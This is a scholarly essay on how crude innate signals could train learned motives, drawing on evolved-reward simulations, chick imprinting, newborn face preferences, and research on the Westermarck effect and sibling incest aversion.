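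However a value persists, the learner first needs a suitable signal to acquire it. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) proves this for a simulated child that can give water to someone else. The child's input included the other person's thirst, but its reward did not depend on what happened to that person. Swapping every label of harm and benefit in the simulated world left the child's behaviour exactly the same. The result also covers a child who imitates others and receives praise, if neither the examples nor the praise depend on how the recipient fares. It holds for any learning rule, but only under the paper's assumptions. By the same reasoning, Nina could not learn to value her classmates' admiration for its own sake unless some reward, example or praise in her life had varied with whether people admired her.

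### Rewards found by simulated evolution

All these learners start with some innate reward. Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that this is necessary, because learning can improve an animal's behaviour only if the animal has some inborn way of judging how its actions affect its chances of reproducing. Pain, for example, is an inborn way of judging actions that cause injury. Several researchers have simulated how such judgements might evolve.

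*Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) describes the best-known early simulation, in which agents moved around a grid containing food, predators and hiding places. *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life* (Mitchell and Forrest, 1993) explains how it worked. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. One rated how good the agent's situation was, and its settings stayed fixed for life. The other chose the agent's moves and learned from the ratings, so that a move became more likely if the rating rose after it. Evolution, not a programmer, shaped the ratings, because agents that inherited useful ones, such as a high rating for being near food, tended to live longer and leave more offspring.

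Populations that could both evolve and learn survived longest. Those that only learned survived almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran each kind of population 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 time steps.

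| Population | Mean survival (time steps) |
|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed networks, with neither | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The results came out in the original order, but adding evolution to learning gained only about 60 steps, which is modest support for the importance of evolved goals. The limit of 2,000 steps may hide some of the benefit, since the population was still alive at the limit in 479 of the 4,000 runs with both evolution and learning, compared with 347 of the runs with learning only.

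Mitchell and Forrest also write that in early generations, the genes that made nearness to food feel good varied little between agents, while the genes for initial behaviour varied more. Later this reversed. By then agents approached food from birth, so they had less need of a rating to teach them to. Ackley and Littman did not fully analyse this effect, but it suggests that inborn goals matter most when the right behaviour has to be learned. The behaviour that earns respect differs between a school playground and a Tsimane village meeting, so if status has mattered to reproduction, evolution has had little opportunity to replace the goal of gaining status with a fixed habit.

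Singh and colleagues looked for the innate rewards that would best serve a learner. In one experiment, their agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it in the step after opening the box. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and measured how much the agent ate over its life, averaged over 200 simulated worlds. In one condition, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps, half the agent's life. The best reward function gave a high reward for eating, but it also reduced the penalty for hunger at the moment a box opened, from −0.05 to −0.01. The agent therefore spent the foodless half of its life opening boxes and was already doing so when food appeared.

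Their other experiment produced a much larger difference. A simulated bird searched three short corridors for a worm that it could see only on reaching it. Whenever the bird ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate on average about one worm in 10,000 steps, because it kept expecting food where it had found food before and got stuck. A bird that moved at random ate about 61, and a bird with the best reward function ate about 409. That function weighted eating at 0.147 and actions the bird had not taken recently at 0.989.

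Selection can therefore favour an innate reward for something that has no direct benefit, as long as it leads the learner to things that are beneficial. An innate pleasure in friendly attention could have evolved this way, if children who enjoyed attention learned more or received better care. The simulations make this plausible, but none tested it.

Evolved rewards can also go wrong in conditions that were absent when they evolved, as when a taste for sugar that evolved before soft drinks existed meets soft drinks. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used an evolutionary search to choose how much to reward agents for four simple events while they solved puzzles with keys and locked doors. The events were seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. The best reward from the search helped on a puzzle that the search had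 not included, but only 4 of 20 agents solved it, compared with all 20 agents whose rewards Metoyer had fitted by hand to that kind of puzzle. Metoyer then gave agents a button, also absent from the search, that instantly satisfied all their needs. On one of the original puzzles, the average success rate over training fell from 83% to 14%.

### From simulated agents to children

A simulation can show that a mechanism is enough to produce some behaviour, given what its designers have supplied. It can also reveal results that few people would guess, such as a bird rewarded only for eating that eats less than one that moves at random. But children may reach the same behaviour by another route, and the designers may have supplied something that a child has to work out. Singh and colleagues gave their agent the state of each box as an input, and Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent received approval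 directly as reward. A baby has to discover approval in faces, voices and hands, and none of these simulations covers that step.

Some models of social motives build the motive in from the start. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) adds to each agent's environmental reward a social reward that depends on how its contribution compares with the group average. Such a model may explain how people who want a good reputation behave together, but it cannot explain how they came to want one. In *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018), the social reward itself evolves, but the researchers chose which social features it could respond to. They also selected reward networks by the total score of a group of five players, which favors altruism in a way that natural selection may not have.

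*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes the same gap more generally. In artificial intelligence, engineers provide the reward function, while biologists credit evolution with it. Theories that derive reward from keeping the body in balance still rely on evolution to explain the body's set points.

Another weakness of simulations is that a period of training on navigation tasks does not correspond to any particular age. It is also unclear how the balance between different rewards should change as a learner grows up. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an evolutionary search to find schedules for changing this balance, but a schedule that suits an artificial agent may not match how the balance changes in childhood.

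Researchers can simulate children's learning more realistically by basing the simulated caregiver on real ones. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (2026) uses recorded conversations between children and their caregivers to train models that predict, from what a child says, how positively the adult will respond. The researchers then freeze these models and use their predictions as rewards for a child-like language model. The recordings do not show how rewarding the children found the adults' replies, so the researchers still had to assume that a positive response works as a reward.

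## How a crude innate detector can train a better one

Genes can also guide learning without rewards. Suppose a newly hatched chick has an inborn circuit that fires at anything roughly hen-like. It would miss the mother in poor light and sometimes fire at other hens. Another part of the brain registers what else the chick sees when the circuit fires, and so learns to recognise the mother. Once it does this better than the inborn circuit, it can take over making the chick follow her. The inborn signal acts as a label, like a parent saying "cow" while pointing at a picture of one, and it can do this whether or not it feels good to the chick.

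This avoids Turner's difficulty. Genes can't specify in advance which cells will represent the mother, but they don't need to, because the learning circuit strengthens its connections with whichever cells are active when the label arrives.

### A worked example

A very simple rule for learning from labels is:

p ← p + α(y − p)

- p is the learner's estimate of how often the inborn detector fires at the bird now in view.
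- y is 1 if the detector fires this time and 0 if it does not.
- α is the learning rate, as before.

Unlike the temporal-difference rule, this rule has no term for what the learner expects next, because the label is only about what is in view. If α is 1 the first time the chick sees a particular bird, 1/2 the second time, 1/3 the third time and so on, p is exactly the fraction of those sightings in which the detector fired.

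Suppose the chick sees its mother 50 times and ten other hens 5 times each. The detector fires on 40 of the 50 views of the mother and 5 of the 50 views of other hens, so it is right on 85 of the 100 views (40 where it correctly fires and 45 where it correctly doesn't). The learner can tell the birds apart, and it treats a bird as the mother if p is above one half.

| Where the false alarms fall | Bird | Views | Alarms | p | Treated as mother? |
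|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On five different hens | Mother | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | yes |
| | Each of those five hens | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | no |
| | Each of the other five | 5 | 0 | 0 | no |
| All on one aunt | Mother | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | yes |
| | Aunt | 5 | 5 | 1 | yes |
| | Each of the other nine | 5 | 0 | 0 | no |

If the false alarms are scattered, the trained learner would be right on all 100 views, although the detector that trained it was wrong on 15 of them. If all five false alarms occur on views of the aunt, the learner would be right on 95 views, but it will follow her whenever it sees her. More views might correct this, since p would fall to 0.2 after 20 further views of her without an alarm. But if the detector responds to something permanent about her, such as an unusually large comb, more views will only reinforce the mistake.

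The learner also depends on its own concepts, because the label can pick out an individual only if the learner already represents individuals. If it could not tell one hen from another, it would find that the detector fired on 45% of all views, so it would reject every bird. It would then be right only 50 times, fewer than the detector.

### Imprinting in chicks and goslings

Filial imprinting, in which a young animal learns to recognise and stay close to a parent, looks much like this. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* credits Douglas Spalding with the original description. Konrad Lorenz later made imprinting famous with goslings that followed him as if he were their parent.

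Chicks have preferences before they have seen anything. They strongly tend to approach conspicuous moving objects, according to *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object*, and they also favour red, things that move by themselves, and face-like patterns. In *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, chicks of three breeds with no visual experience could approach either a stuffed hen or a scrambled one. They preferred the intact hen during the first five minutes, with no clear difference between breeds, though the breeds differed over the whole test.

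This inborn preference is crude. It depends on features of the head and neck, and chicks will also approach a stuffed duck or even a stuffed polecat, a predator (McCabe, 2026, *Filial Imprinting*). The preference does not develop in chicks that sit quietly in a dark incubator, but the mild stress of handling is enough to trigger it.

Exposure then changes what the chick prefers. In experiments that McCabe reviews, chicks spent 15 minutes with either a rotating red box or a rotating blue cylinder, both lit from inside. Two days later they still preferred the one they had seen. An hour of exposure did not make the preference stronger, but the preference was harder to disturb when the chick was shown the other object the next day.

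In another experiment, each chick first chose between the box and the cylinder, and the next day spent two one-hour sessions with the one it had liked less. The researchers scored its preference before and after these sessions on a scale where 50 means no preference and 100 means the chick approached only the object from those sessions. The average rose from 39.8 to 73.0, so two hours of exposure were enough to reverse an initial preference.

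With more time, chicks can learn fine distinctions. After four 50-minute sessions with a lifelike model of a fowl, they could tell it from another model with similar plumage, whereas their innate preference is crude enough to extend to polecats. To do this, a chick has to work out that the front and side views of a hen belong to the same bird. Seeing the views close together in time seems to help. When researchers quickly alternated two views of a model hen, chicks were slower to learn to tell the views apart afterwards, as if they had grouped them together. Chicks also go through a phase of preferring things slightly different from what they have just seen, which would lead them to look at their mother from new angles.

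A bird can even learn something abstract. Ducklings that had imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape later preferred new matching pairs over mismatched ones, while those that had imprinted on a mismatched pair preferred new mismatched pairs. No receptor responds to sameness, so this is a small example of a young animal becoming attached to a relation.

### The sensitive period

Imprinting happens within a few days of hatching. Thyroid hormones help control when this sensitive period ends, but extra hormones cannot keep it open beyond about ten days. In the rule above, the end of the period would correspond to α falling to nearly zero. The estimate p would then barely change, even if the inborn detector never fired again. This could explain how a response outlasts the signal that taught it, which was hard to explain with rewards alone. It would also preserve mistakes, such as the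 attachment of goslings to the zoologist Konrad Lorenz.

Real chicks are less rigid than this. Imprinting can influence behaviour at least until the start of adulthood, but when chicks that had imprinted on a box or cylinder later lived with other chicks, their preference for the object weakened.

### Does the inborn preference really supply a label?

Neuroscientists have good evidence that the inborn preference for face-like objects and the learning depend on different parts of the brain. Imprinting requires a region of the chick's forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). Chicks do not imprint if experimenters remove the IMM beforehand, but *Visual Imprinting in Birds* reports that damage to the IMM leaves the preference intact. Cells in the IMM also become more responsive to an object after the chick has imprinted on it. In one experiment, researchers stimulated the IMM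 with electrical pulses at one of two rates for a total of five hours, and the chicks later approached a light flashing at the rate they had received.

It is less clear how the two parts interact. In the usual account, the two-process theory, the inborn preference leads chicks to approach and pay attention to animals, and imprinting then teaches them the features of whatever they approached. This differs from the labelling scheme because the preference only determines what the chick sees. Chicks readily imprint on red boxes, so imprinting doesn't require a hen detector to fire. But a rotating box moves and stands out, so the label may come from a simpler detector for moving, conspicuous objects. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* notes that chicks imprint more strongly on objects that they spontaneously approach, which both accounts predict. To distinguish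 between them, an experimenter would have to silence the inborn circuit while keeping the chick looking at the object.

Imprinting alone would not show that chicks have an inborn detector. In *Imprinting in Autonomous Artificial Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, artificial agents equipped with curiosity and reinforcement learning developed imprinting when they grew up together. The preferences chicks show before they have any experience are better evidence for an inborn detector.

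### Newborn babies and faces

The research on chicks led John Morton and Mark Johnson to propose a similar theory about people. In their theory, babies are born with a simple face detector, Conspec, which directs their attention to faces. A separate system in the cortex, Conlern, then learns what particular faces look like. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* describes a more recent version in which Conspec lies below the cortex, works from blurry, large-scale patterns and stays active throughout life. That location would fit with Blumberg and Adolph's claim that the cortex does not yet control eye and head movements at birth.

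The main evidence comes from what babies follow with their eyes and heads. *Origins of Knowledge* cites experiments by Goren and colleagues and by Johnson and colleagues with babies a few hours old. The babies followed a moving pattern with two eye-like spots above a mouth-like spot better than scrambled, blank or upside-down versions. They could have learned something about faces in those few hours, since newborns already prefer their mother's face to a stranger's. But *Face detection mechanisms* cites reports that babies prefer face-like patterns a few minutes after birth and even in the womb. Chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns.

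Others think that babies respond to top-heavy patterns rather than to faces as such. A face has more in its upper half than in its lower half, and the part of the retina that sees the upper visual field may be more sensitive. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes an experiment in which newborns preferred patterns with more elements at the top, whether or not they resembled a face. This does not fit easily with the earlier experiments, in which babies followed face-like patterns better than other top-heavy ones. According to *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy*, newborns also prefer open eyes to closed ones and a direct gaze to an averted one. A preference for top-heavy patterns doesn't explain either of these, so it is probably not the full explanation.

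Even if newborns prefer top-heavy patterns in general rather than faces specifically, that preference could help train a face detector. It would still direct a baby towards faces if faces were the most common top-heavy things near the cot. By three months, infants prefer faces but no longer consistently prefer other top-heavy patterns, as would be expected if a rough bias had helped train a more exact detector. But their vision is also maturing over this period and their looking is becoming less automatic, so the timing alone does not prove that the early bias helped train the later preference.

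Other primates may not work this way, since the macaques that Arcaro and colleagues raised without exposure to faces showed no such bias by the time they were tested.

### Cannell's proxy matching

Jacob Cannell thinks that evolution used crude detectors to solve the symbol grounding problem in general. He calls the method correlation-guided proxy matching in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), an essay about how to build altruistic AI. An old, hardwired circuit contains a rough approximation (the proxy) of a concept that the newer, learning parts of the brain will probably form. At some stage of development, the proxy and the learned concept tend to be active at the same time. This correlation lets the old circuit find the concept and connect to it. The old circuit can then use whatever the brain later learns about the concept.

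Cannell holds that the match must happen in a critical window and fails if early life is too unlike the environment in which the proxy evolved. He cites imprinting as an example of such failures. He also applies the idea to lust, fear, anger and love, but the evidence for these is much thinner. Chamberlain warns in a review of imprinting research that differences in method make it hard to tell whether even the various forms of imprinting share a mechanism.

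Cannell's list does not include status. He attributes the ambition for status mainly to empowerment, a general drive to increase one's influence over what happens next. Such influence is useful for almost any later goal. So even if proxy matching explains love, the wish to be admired may still need a different explanation.

### Byrnes's short-term predictors

In the 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes describes a similar mechanism in more detail. His "short-term predictor" takes activity from the world model as input and outputs a guess. An innate signal, the supervisor, then shows what the guess should have been. The difference between the guess and this signal corrects the next guess, as in the rule above.

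His main example is fear of spiders. An inborn detector in the brainstem responds to small, skittering things by triggering a jolt of arousal. It wrongly fires at centipedes and misses a venomous spider that sits still. The predictor learns which concepts tend to accompany the jolt, including the word "spider", and its output can then trigger the jolt by itself. A person can therefore shiver when told there is a spider behind her, even though nothing has set off her inborn detector.

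The predictor would learn false associations if it learned from whatever the person was thinking about when the detector fired. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of someone who is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears, and who would then learn to fear Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes two safeguards. The detector forces attention onto the spider, which interrupts the daydream before the predictor updates. The brainstem can also change the predictor's learning rate from moment to moment, and set it to zero when the person's thoughts are unrelated to the signal. This adjustable rate is more flexible than Cannell's window, which closes once.

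A reader objected that this is still not selective enough. If a spider lands on an old exercise bike, the person also attends to the bike, but people do not usually become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepts that the predictor learns a little fear of the bike, the basement and the lighting. The fear is too weak to notice unless all these things occur together again, or spiders keep appearing on bikes in different places. Uneventful encounters with other bikes would wear it away, which is also why scattered false alarms did the chick no harm.

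### Reading another person's feelings

Another person's admiration is harder for an innate detector to recognise than a spider, because the feeling is inside that person's head. Cannell supposes that people have many innate indicators of others' emotions, which could serve as proxies for the emotions themselves. Byrnes doubts that innate responses to facial expressions are the main explanation, partly because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He suggests that the brain first learns to recognise a person's own feelings, then uses what it has learned to interpret other people's.

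1. When Nina attends to how her own body feels, a predictor learns which concept in her world model accompanies the innate signal for pleasure. It learns only at these times.
2. Her world model also learns that pleasure goes with smiling.
3. A classmate turns to look at her. Inborn detectors for people trigger what Byrnes calls the social attention reflex, which directs her attention to the classmate and, for a fraction of a second, away from her own body.
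4. The classmate is smiling. This activates the concept of smiling, which weakly activates the concept of pleasure.
5. The predictor responds as if Nina herself were pleased. Its learning rate is zero, so it does not learn from the fact that she may not be.
6. A gate that opens only during the reflex passes the signal on, and innate circuits can treat it as information about somebody else.

Byrnes calls this brief association between a person and a feeling a "transient empathetic simulation", though he admits that even this name may be too grand. It can convey that the classmate seems pleased, but not what she is thinking or looking at, because the hypothalamus and brainstem could not use that information.

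If the mechanism exists, it would help explain why Rita's remark hurts even though her voice is pleasant. The listener's world model can connect her words to the idea of her contempt, and that idea to an unpleasant feeling. A predictor could also learn to trigger the reflex at the mere thought of a person, so a typed insult would hurt too.

Byrnes suggests that the innate circuits then use the signal to make another person's pleasure feel good if that person counts as a friend and bad if she counts as an enemy, and that the effect is stronger when the encounter seems important. He derives compassion, spite and approval reward from this circuit. Rats will free a trapped companion if they are on friendly terms with it, which seems to fit his account. But Byrnes concedes that this behavior does not require his circuit, since rats may simply find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

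A reader doubted the step from seeing a smile to feeling pleasure, because thinking "she is happy" is very different from feeling happy. Byrnes replies that the two need only overlap, as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" both involve the idea of juggling. The same reader asked why people don't convince themselves that everyone is happy and enjoy the feeling. Byrnes answers that the world model limits what a person can believe at will. Part of his reasoning depends on details of brain algorithms that he declines to publish, so others cannot check that part.

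### How much of this has neural support

Byrnes is very confident about the inborn detectors and the short-term predictors, fairly confident about the method of reading feelings, and much less sure about particular social instincts. The research on chicks supports the general distinction between an inborn preference and a learned memory, but it doesn't show where in the brain the inborn preference arises. Byrnes expects visual detectors of this kind to be in or near the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes a study that compared chicks with and without the preference for a hen and found no significant difference in a marker of activity in the tectum, the bird equivalent of the superior colliculus. Other work links chicks' preference for certain kinds of movement to the lateral septum, which Byrnes suggests as a possible location for learned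 predictors. These findings give his proposal little support, but they don't refute it, because a region can be active without doing the detecting.

The social attention reflex and the gate are conjecture. Byrnes guesses that the hypothalamus controls the reflex, and he lists several areas that might hold the predictor for feelings but says he does not know which one does. To look for the reflex, he proposes finding the brainstem cells that detect faces, tracing where they send their signals, and studying each destination. If none of those destinations could turn attention away from the body, the theory would lack a mechanism for distinguishing another person's pleasure from one's own.

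## How growing up together could produce sexual aversion

No sense organ detects genetic relatedness, just as none detects rank, yet relatedness seems to affect what people want. Most people feel no sexual desire for their brothers and sisters, and many find the idea disgusting. This aversion could have evolved because children of close relatives are more often ill. Close relatives often carry the same harmful recessive genes, which do damage only when a child inherits a copy from each parent. But a brother looks much like any other boy, so whatever makes his sister avoid him sexually must rely on cues, meaning things she can observe that usually go with kinship.

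Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, point out that a brain could learn from experience which cues predict relatedness only if it already knew who was related. A baby's sickness might indicate that its parents were related, but only after they had conceived it. Lieberman and colleagues conclude that genes must specify the cues.

This is a good argument about how people could estimate kinship, but it doesn't show that they need to. Siblings usually grow up together, so if something about a shared childhood dulls desire for reasons unrelated to kinship, most siblings will avoid sex with each other even if nothing in their brains tracks relatedness.

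### Westermarck and Freud

Westermarck, a Finnish sociologist, proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood become averse to sex with each other. He thought this tendency was innate and had evolved because such people are usually kin. If he was right, a man should feel the aversion towards an adopted sister he grew up with but not towards a biological sister he first meets at thirty.

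Freud disagreed, arguing that societies would not need a taboo on incest unless people had incestuous urges to repress (Fraley and Marks, 2010, *Westermarck, Freud, and the Incest Taboo*). In his theory, as a Pearson textbook describes it, a boy desires his mother, fears that his father will retaliate, and pushes the desire out of awareness. His later horror of incest is a defence against that desire. According to the textbook, this does not explain why societies need an explicit taboo, particularly on incest between brothers and sisters. The theory is also hard to test, because both horror of incest and desire for it would count as evidence.

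### How closeness might dull desire

The simplest way to develop Westermarck's idea is to suppose that children have a dedicated kin detector with a sensitive period. It would resemble imprinting, except that the child would learn whom to avoid as a mate instead of whom to follow. Researchers who studied arranged marriages in Taiwan and communal child-rearing in Israel placed the sensitive period in the first few years of life.

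Robin Fox, the anthropologist who coined the term "Westermarck effect" in 1962, thought ordinary conditioning might be enough to produce the aversion. Young children who grow up together wrestle, and on Fox's account this can cause excitement that has no outlet. The frustration becomes associated with the playmate, and the association outlasts puberty. Siblings whose society kept them from touching each other would miss this experience, so Fox expected them to desire each other as adults and to need strict taboos. Westermarck and Freud could then both be right, about different societies. Fox's account also requires frustration to be innately unpleasant. In the temporal-difference rule, a reward that never arrives only brings a value down to zero, which would produce indifference rather than aversion.

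In other accounts, the aversion comes mainly from care. The philosopher Robert Wilson, in *Incest, Incest Avoidance, and Attachment*, builds on the psychiatrist Mark Erickson's distinction between attachment based on care and attachment based on sex. Care-based attachment grows slowly out of feeding, comforting, hugging, play and protection. Wilson proposes that humans and other primates feel sexually inhibited or indifferent towards those they became attached to in this way when either of them was a child.

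This rule applies to parents as well as siblings. That is an advantage because the clinical literature on incest is mostly about adults who abuse children, and a theory about children growing up together doesn't directly apply to those adults. The rule also allows for one-sided attachment. If a daughter is attached to a father who never became attached to her, she would be inhibited and he would not.

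Fraley and Marks prefer a more general explanation, habituation, in which people who see each other every day lose sexual interest in each other, as many married couples do. Fraley and Marks combine this with the biologist Patrick Bateson's suggestion that early familiarity also shapes a preference for strangers who slightly resemble one's family. Bateson found that Japanese quail responded most to first or second cousins, and less to siblings or unrelated birds.

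Finally, children may learn the aversion from adults. A parent who looks appalled or speaks sharply provides a teaching signal, and the child learns from the word "sister" whom it concerns. This account can explain the role of the concept of a sibling more easily than any of the others, but it must also explain why the adults were appalled.

| Account | Siblings raised apart | Unrelated children raised together | What else should matter |
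|---|---|---|---|
| Kin detector | Little or no aversion | Aversion | The age at which they lived together, or for how long |
| Frustrated play | No aversion | Aversion | How much physical play they had |
| Attachment | No inhibition | Inhibition, if they formed a caring bond | The quality of care |
| Habituation | No loss of interest | Loss of interest | How constant the contact was |
| Punishment and taboo | Aversion, once they know they are siblings | None, unless adults forbid it | What adults taught them |

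These two cases can distinguish the taboo account from the others, but they do little to help us choose among a kin detector, frustrated play, attachment and habituation. For that, we need to know which features of a shared childhood produce the aversion, and whether they affect anything besides sexual desire. Wilson thinks researchers have made too little use of one source of evidence on the first of the two cases, sexual relationships between relatives who had been separated by adoption.

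### One estimate from two cues

Lieberman and colleagues offer the most detailed model of a kin detector. In their model, the brain keeps a "kinship index" for each familiar person, an estimate of how closely related that person is. Two cues determine it:

- **Maternal association.** Did you see your own mother caring for this person as a newborn?
- **Co-residence.** How many years did you live with this person while you were growing up?

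A high kinship index makes you more willing to help a person and more averse to sex with them. Seeing your mother nurse a baby is the more reliable cue, since the baby is very probably hers. Only older siblings can use this cue, because the younger ones weren't born yet when the older ones were nursed. Younger siblings have to rely on how many years they have lived with the older ones.

Neither cue requires the concept of a sibling. The index belongs to a particular person, so genes don't have to locate the idea of a sister in the cortex. But the maternal cue is much more complex than a sweet taste. A child who uses it must already recognise its mother and keep track of the baby as it grows into a ten-year-old who looks quite different. Lieberman and colleagues suggest that close contact after birth lets mother and baby identify each other, and that the child can then use the mother to identify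 siblings. If so, the child can use a second cue because of what it learned from an innate one.

### What the surveys found

Nobody can ethically assign children to families at random, so the evidence comes from surveys. For *Does morality have a biological basis?*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003) asked 186 students in California to rank 19 acts by how wrong they were. The acts included a man killing his wife, speeding, and sex or marriage between a brother and sister. The questions were about other people's behaviour, partly because few students would admit their own incestuous wishes.

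Of these students, 112 had a sibling of the opposite sex, and those who had lived longer with such siblings judged sibling incest more harshly. The correlation was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Students who had never lived with their opposite-sex siblings ranked sibling incest about two places lower than the others did.

Full siblings tend to live together longer than half-siblings or step-siblings, so relatedness might have explained the correlation with co-residence. But that correlation fell only to 0.23 when the researchers held relatedness constant, while the correlation with relatedness disappeared when they held co-residence constant. Among the 13 students whose only opposite-sex siblings were step-siblings or adoptive siblings, the correlation with co-residence was 0.61. This supports Westermarck's hypothesis, but with so few people the true correlation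 could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.9.

Lieberman and colleagues also checked whether the students had learned their views from others. Once co-residence was held constant, their parents' apparent strictness about sex did not significantly predict the students' judgements. Years spent living with same-sex siblings made no difference either, which is good evidence against the idea that stable, traditional families produce both long co-residence and strict morals.

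These checks do not rule out more specific lessons. Parents have many more occasions to teach a boy how to behave with his sister if he lives with her for fifteen years than if he lives with her for three, and they have hardly any if he has only brothers. The survey asked about parents' general attitudes to sex, so it would have missed this kind of teaching.

The 2007 study added measures of altruism and personal disgust, and more than 600 people took part. In one part, 154 students reported how many favours they had done each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. In other parts, people rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling. Nearly all the women gave the highest possible rating, so the researchers could use the ratings only for men. The moral judgements appear to come from the same 186 students as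 before, so they are not an independent replication.

The table shows how strongly years of co-residence correlated with each measure. The researchers counted the maternal cue as present if a person had lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth and was certain they shared a biological mother.

| Measure | Maternal cue absent | Maternal cue present |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism towards the sibling | 0.41 (185 pairs) | 0.05 (102 pairs) |
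| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 (47 people) | −0.01 (27 people) |
| Disgust, ranked | 0.33 (114 people) | −0.10 (129 people) |
| Disgust, rated by men | 0.24 (156 pairs) | −0.18 (90 pairs) |

As the model predicts, the number of years siblings lived together mattered only when the maternal cue was missing. People without that cue needed about 14 to 18 years of living together to reach the levels of altruism and aversion found in people who had it. Older siblings can have both cues. For them, the maternal cue correlated with altruism at 0.32, or 0.22 with years of living together held constant. Years of living together correlated with altruism at 0.24, but this fell to 0.04 with the maternal cue held constant.

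The evidence that the maternal cue overrides the number of years siblings lived together is stronger for altruism than for aversion. People with the cue were clearly more altruistic on average, but they scored only slightly higher on the three measures of aversion, and none of these differences was significant at the usual level. The years may also have varied less in this group. If a child lives with a younger sibling from the sibling's birth until the older one turns 18, the number of years depends only on the age gap. The group without the cue included step-siblings who might have moved in at any age, and a wider spread of years makes a correlation easier to find. The survey also had no question about what people had seen their mother do, and the cue was inferred from living arrangements and beliefs about parentage.

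### A sensitive period?

Lieberman and colleagues doubt that there is an early sensitive period. Among people without the maternal cue, total years together predicted three of the four outcomes better than the sibling's age when they first lived together, while that age better predicted the fourth, ranked disgust. People who start living together later also tend to have fewer years together, and the researchers accept that they would need a different sample to separate the two effects. They suggest that earlier studies may have mistaken the maternal cue for a sensitive period, since anyone with that cue has lived with the sibling from the sibling's birth.

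The earlier survey found that years of living together after the age of ten still affected men's judgements, but not women's. Lieberman and colleagues explain this by arguing that women lose more biologically from inbreeding than men do, so evolution would favour women who treat a boy as a brother on less evidence. They proposed this after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

### Is it one estimate?

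The model's most distinctive claim is that a single index governs both helping and desire. Neither frustrated play nor habituation gives a reason to expect that the experiences that produce aversion would also make a person willing to donate a kidney. The similar pattern across the four measures therefore counts in favour of the model over these two accounts.

Greater generosity and weaker attraction towards a sibling do not favour the maternal cue over attachment as an explanation, because attachment formed through caregiving should produce both. An older sister who was there from her brother's birth probably fed, carried and comforted him. If she became attached to him that way, her attachment could explain everything that the maternal cue, seeing her mother care for him, explains. To distinguish the two explanations, a survey would need to find older siblings who watched their mother care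 for a baby but took no part in the care.

One result in the supplement to the 2007 paper fits less well with a single index. Among younger siblings, the researchers compared the effect of co-residence with the effect of believing that a sibling was full, half, step or adoptive. When each was controlled for the other, co-residence predicted all three measures of aversion and belief predicted none. Belief did predict altruism (0.29), while co-residence hardly did (0.12). People may help someone because they know he is their brother, while that knowledge has less influence on desire. The model could account for this by giving altruism an additional input, but altruism and aversion would then have less in common than they appear to in the table.

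Research on faces has also found that sexual aversion and trust can vary separately. *Opposite-sex siblings decrease attraction, but not prosocial attributions, to self-resembling opposite-sex faces* (DeBruine, Jones and colleagues, 2011) used a computer to make strangers' faces resemble the participants. Whether or not they had brothers, women found these "virtual brothers" more trustworthy than other women did. But according to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Sense of Family*, women without brothers were relatively attracted to the faces, while women with brothers were averse to them, especially if they had a younger brother or more than one. A younger brother should have this effect if the maternal cue matters. But if a single index controlled both responses, having brothers should have changed trust as well.

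Much of the research on kinship cues could not have revealed a split like this. Billingsley, Antfolk and colleagues (2018) note in *Cues to paternity* that studies of how men judge whether a child is theirs had generally measured only altruism.

### Experiments in support of Freud

Fraley and Marks think the debate ended too soon. They reasoned that if familiarity makes people attractive and only the taboo suppresses the attraction, people should be drawn to signs of kinship they do not consciously notice. They tested this in three experiments with American undergraduates.

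In the first experiment, 74 students rated the sexual attractiveness of 100 strangers' faces from 1 to 7. Before each face, a photograph appeared for 17 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. Half the students were shown their own opposite-sex parent, and the others were shown another participant's parent. Those shown their own parent gave higher ratings, averaging 3.82 compared with 3.56 for the others.

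The second experiment blended the faces of 20 students into faces of the opposite sex, in proportions from 0% to 45%. These students found the blends more attractive than did 20 others who rated the same pictures. They also gave higher ratings to the unblended faces, though these contained none of their own features. Fraley and Marks think the blended versions had influenced these ratings, and they found no difference between the groups when they looked only at unblended faces shown in the first ten trials.

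In the third experiment, all 39 students rated the same faces, none of which included their own features. The researchers told some of the students that the study was about incest and that the faces included their own features to simulate relatives. These students gave lower ratings than the others.

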